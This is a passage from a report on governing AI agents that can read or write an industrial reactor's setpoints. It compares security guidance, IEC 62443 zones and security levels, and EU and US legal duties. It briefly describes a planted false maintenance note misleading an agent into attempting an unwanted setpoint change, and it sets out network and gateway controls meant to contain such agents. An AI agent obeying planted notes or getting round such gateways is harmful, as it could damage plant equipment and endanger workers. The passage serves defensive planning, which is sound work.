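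Two other recommendations are poorly suited to industrial plants. The agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the matter to a person, but stopping halfway through a sequence can leave a reactor in a worse state. They also want operators to be able to undo an agent's actions, but restoring a setpoint doesn't recover a batch that has already been ruined.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this excludes an agent that changes a reactor's temperature. A plant operator could argue that the gateway's limits make the task low-risk, but the document gives no test for this. In a July 2026 statement, ASD (2026) again recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy later.

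### Advice for plants, written without agents in mind

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* in January 2026. It describes goals rather than minimum requirements and does not mention AI. Under these goals, every connection should start inside the plant so that the firewall needs no open inbound port. An outside system that needs access should go through an intermediary in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the business network. At important boundaries, filters should admit only messages with the expected structure and values.

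The document also says that monitoring and analytics systems should observe operations and not command them. This would permit the reactor's observer agent, but the setpoint agent both analyses data and sends commands, two functions that NCSC wants to keep apart.

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), from CISA and four other US departments and agencies, doesn't mention AI either. Zero trust means checking each request for access instead of trusting a device because it is on the internal network. The guidance warns against copying IT methods wholesale into plants, where availability and safety come first. It recommends read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, which OPC UA's node permissions provide.

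They also advise against connecting IT and OT identity systems. This affects token logins to the bridges, because if the company's identity provider belongs to the business network, an attacker who takes it over could issue tokens for the reactor. A plant that follows the advice would run a separate identity provider for its OT bridges.

| | AI in OT (December 2025) | OT connectivity (January 2026) | Zero trust in OT (April 2026) | Agentic AI (May 2026) |
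|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers agents | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Covers plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by reference |
| Data flow | Pushed out of the plant | Outbound connections, one-way where possible | Mainly one-way, outwards | Separation between agents |
| Who may control | AI only to a limited extent without a person | Not monitoring or analytics systems | Whoever has permission for the data point | Agents only in low-risk tasks |
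| Identity | Distinct AI identity in logs | Audit trail for each employee | Separate IT and OT systems | Own keys for each agent |
| When something fails | Conventional or manual control | Isolation by a tested plan | Isolation agreed with operators | Stop, ask a person, roll back |

All four documents favour minimum permissions, separated networks and monitoring. However, the two on plants in general divide access into human and machine access, and an agent fits neither category well. For example, NCSC asks for multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a security key, when a person connects to a machine. If Mara logs in this way, her login does not verify the commands an agent sends hours later.

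### Zones, conduits and security levels

All the guidance on separated networks draws on ideas that IEC 62443 sets out more systematically. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial automation security, which ISA publishes as ISA/IEC 62443. It has different parts for plant owners, system integrators and product manufacturers.

A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains that a conduit can be physical, electronic or based on a process, so carrying a USB stick between zones can count as a conduit. Zones differ from the Purdue levels, which group equipment by function. Two PLCs at level 1 can be in different zones if one controls a reactor and the other a car-park barrier.

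The owner assesses the risk to each zone and chooses a target security level:

| Level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of automation systems |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation |

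The standard distinguishes this target from the level a product can provide and the level the finished installation achieves. It also divides requirements into seven groups, including authentication, restricted data flow and timely response to events, and a zone can have a different level for each. If the reactor's zone needs SL 2 for authentication, a bridge that connects anonymously falls short until someone reconfigures it.

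The security levels (SLs) are hard to apply to agents because they describe attackers. Planting a false maintenance note takes only simple means and general skills, as in SL 2. But the agent misled by it already has valid access and information about the plant's variables, so the result may resemble the work of an SL 3 attacker.

Ordinary model errors are even harder to classify. In slides for a NIST workshop, Belliardi (2026) quotes a definition of security from a planned new edition of part 1-1, which includes freedom from accidental change as well as from unauthorised access. If an agent writes a setpoint of 85 °C that nobody wanted, that is arguably an accidental change, even though the agent had permission to make it.

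### Where two agents fit in the plant network

The observer agent can run in the business network and needs no connection to the reactor:

1. The PLC sends its readings to the plant's historian.
2. The historian sends copies to a second historian in the DMZ over a one-way link.
3. The agent logs in to the second historian and queries it.

The NCSC recommends this arrangement for sharing plant data in general. If a planted note leads the observer agent to try to change the setpoint, the agent has no path for sending the command. The copies should include status codes and timestamps as well as values.

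The advisory agent can also stay outside. It would write its proposed setpoint to a server in the DMZ instead of to the PLC, and the operator's screen would fetch it from there over a connection that starts inside the plant.

The setpoint agent needs a path to the PLC. It should have its own zone inside the plant, because it has different security needs from the PLC and from the operator's screen. These are its permitted connections, assuming that the model runs on a server in that zone:

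| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's screen | Agent zone | Orders to the agent |
| Agent's bridge | Command gateway | Reads of the reactor's variables, writes to one setpoint |
| Command gateway | Reactor's PLC | The same requests, after the gateway's checks |
| Command gateway | Operator's screen | Requests for approval, warnings |
| Agent zone and gateway | Log server | Log entries, one way |
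| Agent zone | Safety system, other PLCs, email, internet | Nothing |

A simple firewall can enforce which computers may connect, but distinguishing a read from a write requires deep packet inspection, which examines the content of each message. To inspect encrypted messages, the firewall would need the keys, and an attacker who took it over could then read the traffic too. The plant could also open the agent's conduit only during the cooling phase of a batch, in line with NCSC's advice to enable connections only when someone needs them.

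If the model runs in the cloud, the agent zone needs one more connection, from the runner through the DMZ to the model's provider. The runner opens it from inside, which satisfies the rule that connections must start in the plant. But the rule doesn't prevent commands from coming back through that connection, and the provider's reply contains the next tool call, such as "set 79 °C". A data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, would block these replies, but that would also cut the agent off from its model. NCSC advises against getting around this limit by installing two diodes in opposite directions with ordinary software behind them.

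### Is IEC 62443 enough?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says in Labs's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits permit only communication the plant has explicitly allowed, so if AI inside a control product tries to contact the internet, the firewall blocks it.

This argument works well for AI that leaks recipes or contacts unknown servers, and it also applies to the observer agent, which has no path to the reactor. It doesn't help much with the setpoint agent, whose dangerous commands use an allowed connection. If the agent writes 85 °C, the message comes from the right computer, over the right conduit, to the right variable. The command gateway refuses it only because an engineer has entered a limit of 82 °C. A plant could follow the rules on zones and conduits and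 never set that limit.

Reynolds was talking about AI embedded in control products, so the remark doesn't necessarily apply to every agent. Others in the same article want more safeguards for AI tools in plants. Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems advises denying them direct access to production equipment and having a person approve any change they recommend for critical infrastructure.

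The nine agencies write that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require. This is compatible with Reynolds's view, which concerns a security standard for plants rather than standards for AI. A plant can have a mature security standard and still lack an accepted way to show that a model's setpoints are reliable enough.

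ISA's official position lies between the two. ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI* describes IEC 62443 as a foundation for securing automation with AI, but adds that AI brings its own risks, such as poor data, model drift and new kinds of attack. ANSI, which coordinates US standards, reports that NIST is developing a version of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. That could fill part of the gap, though such frameworks are voluntary too.

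### Duties under EU law

Three EU laws matter most, and each binds different organisations.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers that sell connected hardware or software in the EU, including PLCs and commercial bridge software. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, new products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and a way to record access and changes to data. A commercial bridge that connects anonymously unless the buyer changes its settings may have trouble meeting the requirement for secure defaults. Free software that a developer publishes outside any commercial activity is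 exempt, so a plant that downloads such a bridge can't rely on the Act to make it secure.

The NIS2 directive applies to medium-sized and large plant operators in listed sectors, including energy, water, chemicals, food and some manufacturing. They must take measures to manage their cybersecurity risks, including access control, supplier security and business continuity, and company management must approve and oversee these measures. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many were late. Germany's law took effect in December 2025. NIS2 doesn't mention agents, but an agent with write access to a reactor is part of the risk that a covered chemical company has to manage.

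The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical reactors aren't on that list, though an AI safety component of a machine can qualify as high-risk under separate product rules. Whether an agent counts as a safety component depends partly on its task. An agent that adjusts the temperature to improve a product's colour probably doesn't, while one that a waterworks uses to detect dangerous pressure could. Allowing an agent to trigger emergency shutdowns, as Sharif's draft does, therefore has legal as well as technical consequences.

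Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Plant owners should check the current amended text before relying on any of these dates.

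### Duties under US rules

The US has no general federal law on AI agents in plants. Duties depend on the industry:

| Industry | Binding rule | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission and large power stations | Reliability standards known as NERC CIP | At higher-impact sites, owners must justify each permitted connection and block the rest |
| Major pipelines | Security directives from the Transportation Security Administration, since 2021 | Operators must separate IT from OT and control access; the directives lapse unless the agency renews them |
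| Drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Utilities must assess risks to their automated systems every five years |
| Plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | Process safety rules from the workplace safety agency OSHA | Plants must review changes to process technology before making them |

Like the guidance, the electricity rules distinguish between people and machines in a way that is hard to apply to agents. Their multi-factor requirement for remote access has applied to sessions that a person starts, not to communication between systems. An agent that works overnight on an engineer's order could count as either. Since 1 April 2026, owners of lower-impact sites have also had to be able to identify and disable a supplier's remote access, which would include access through an agent.

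For a US version of the reactor, the OSHA rule is probably the most useful. It predates language models by decades, but if the plant holds enough hazardous material, replacing an operator's decisions with an agent's would probably count as a change that the plant must review for its effect on safety and health. The plant must also train affected staff before the change takes effect.

A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and its status may have changed since.

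### What a plant must do and what it should do

For the reactor's setpoint agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Measure | EU chemical company covered by NIS2 | US plant covered by OSHA's process safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the agent's cybersecurity risks | Binding | Advice |
| Review the safety of the change before installation | Depends on other safety law | Binding |
| Control who can access the agent | Binding in general terms | Advice |
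| Log the agent under its own identity | Advice | Advice |
| Have a person approve large setpoint changes | Advice, unless the agent is a high-risk system | Advice |
| Report a significant cyber incident | Binding | Depends on CISA's rule |
| Divide the network under IEC 62443 | Advice | Advice |

Advice can still acquire legal weight. If the EU recognises part of IEC 62443 as a harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers that follow that part can presume that their products meet the requirements it covers. Plants can also make the agencies' recommendations binding on suppliers by writing them into supply contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance requirements for agents to grow and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). For the setpoint agent, those records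 would include the risk assessment, the list of permitted connections, and the reason for the gateway's 82 °C limit.
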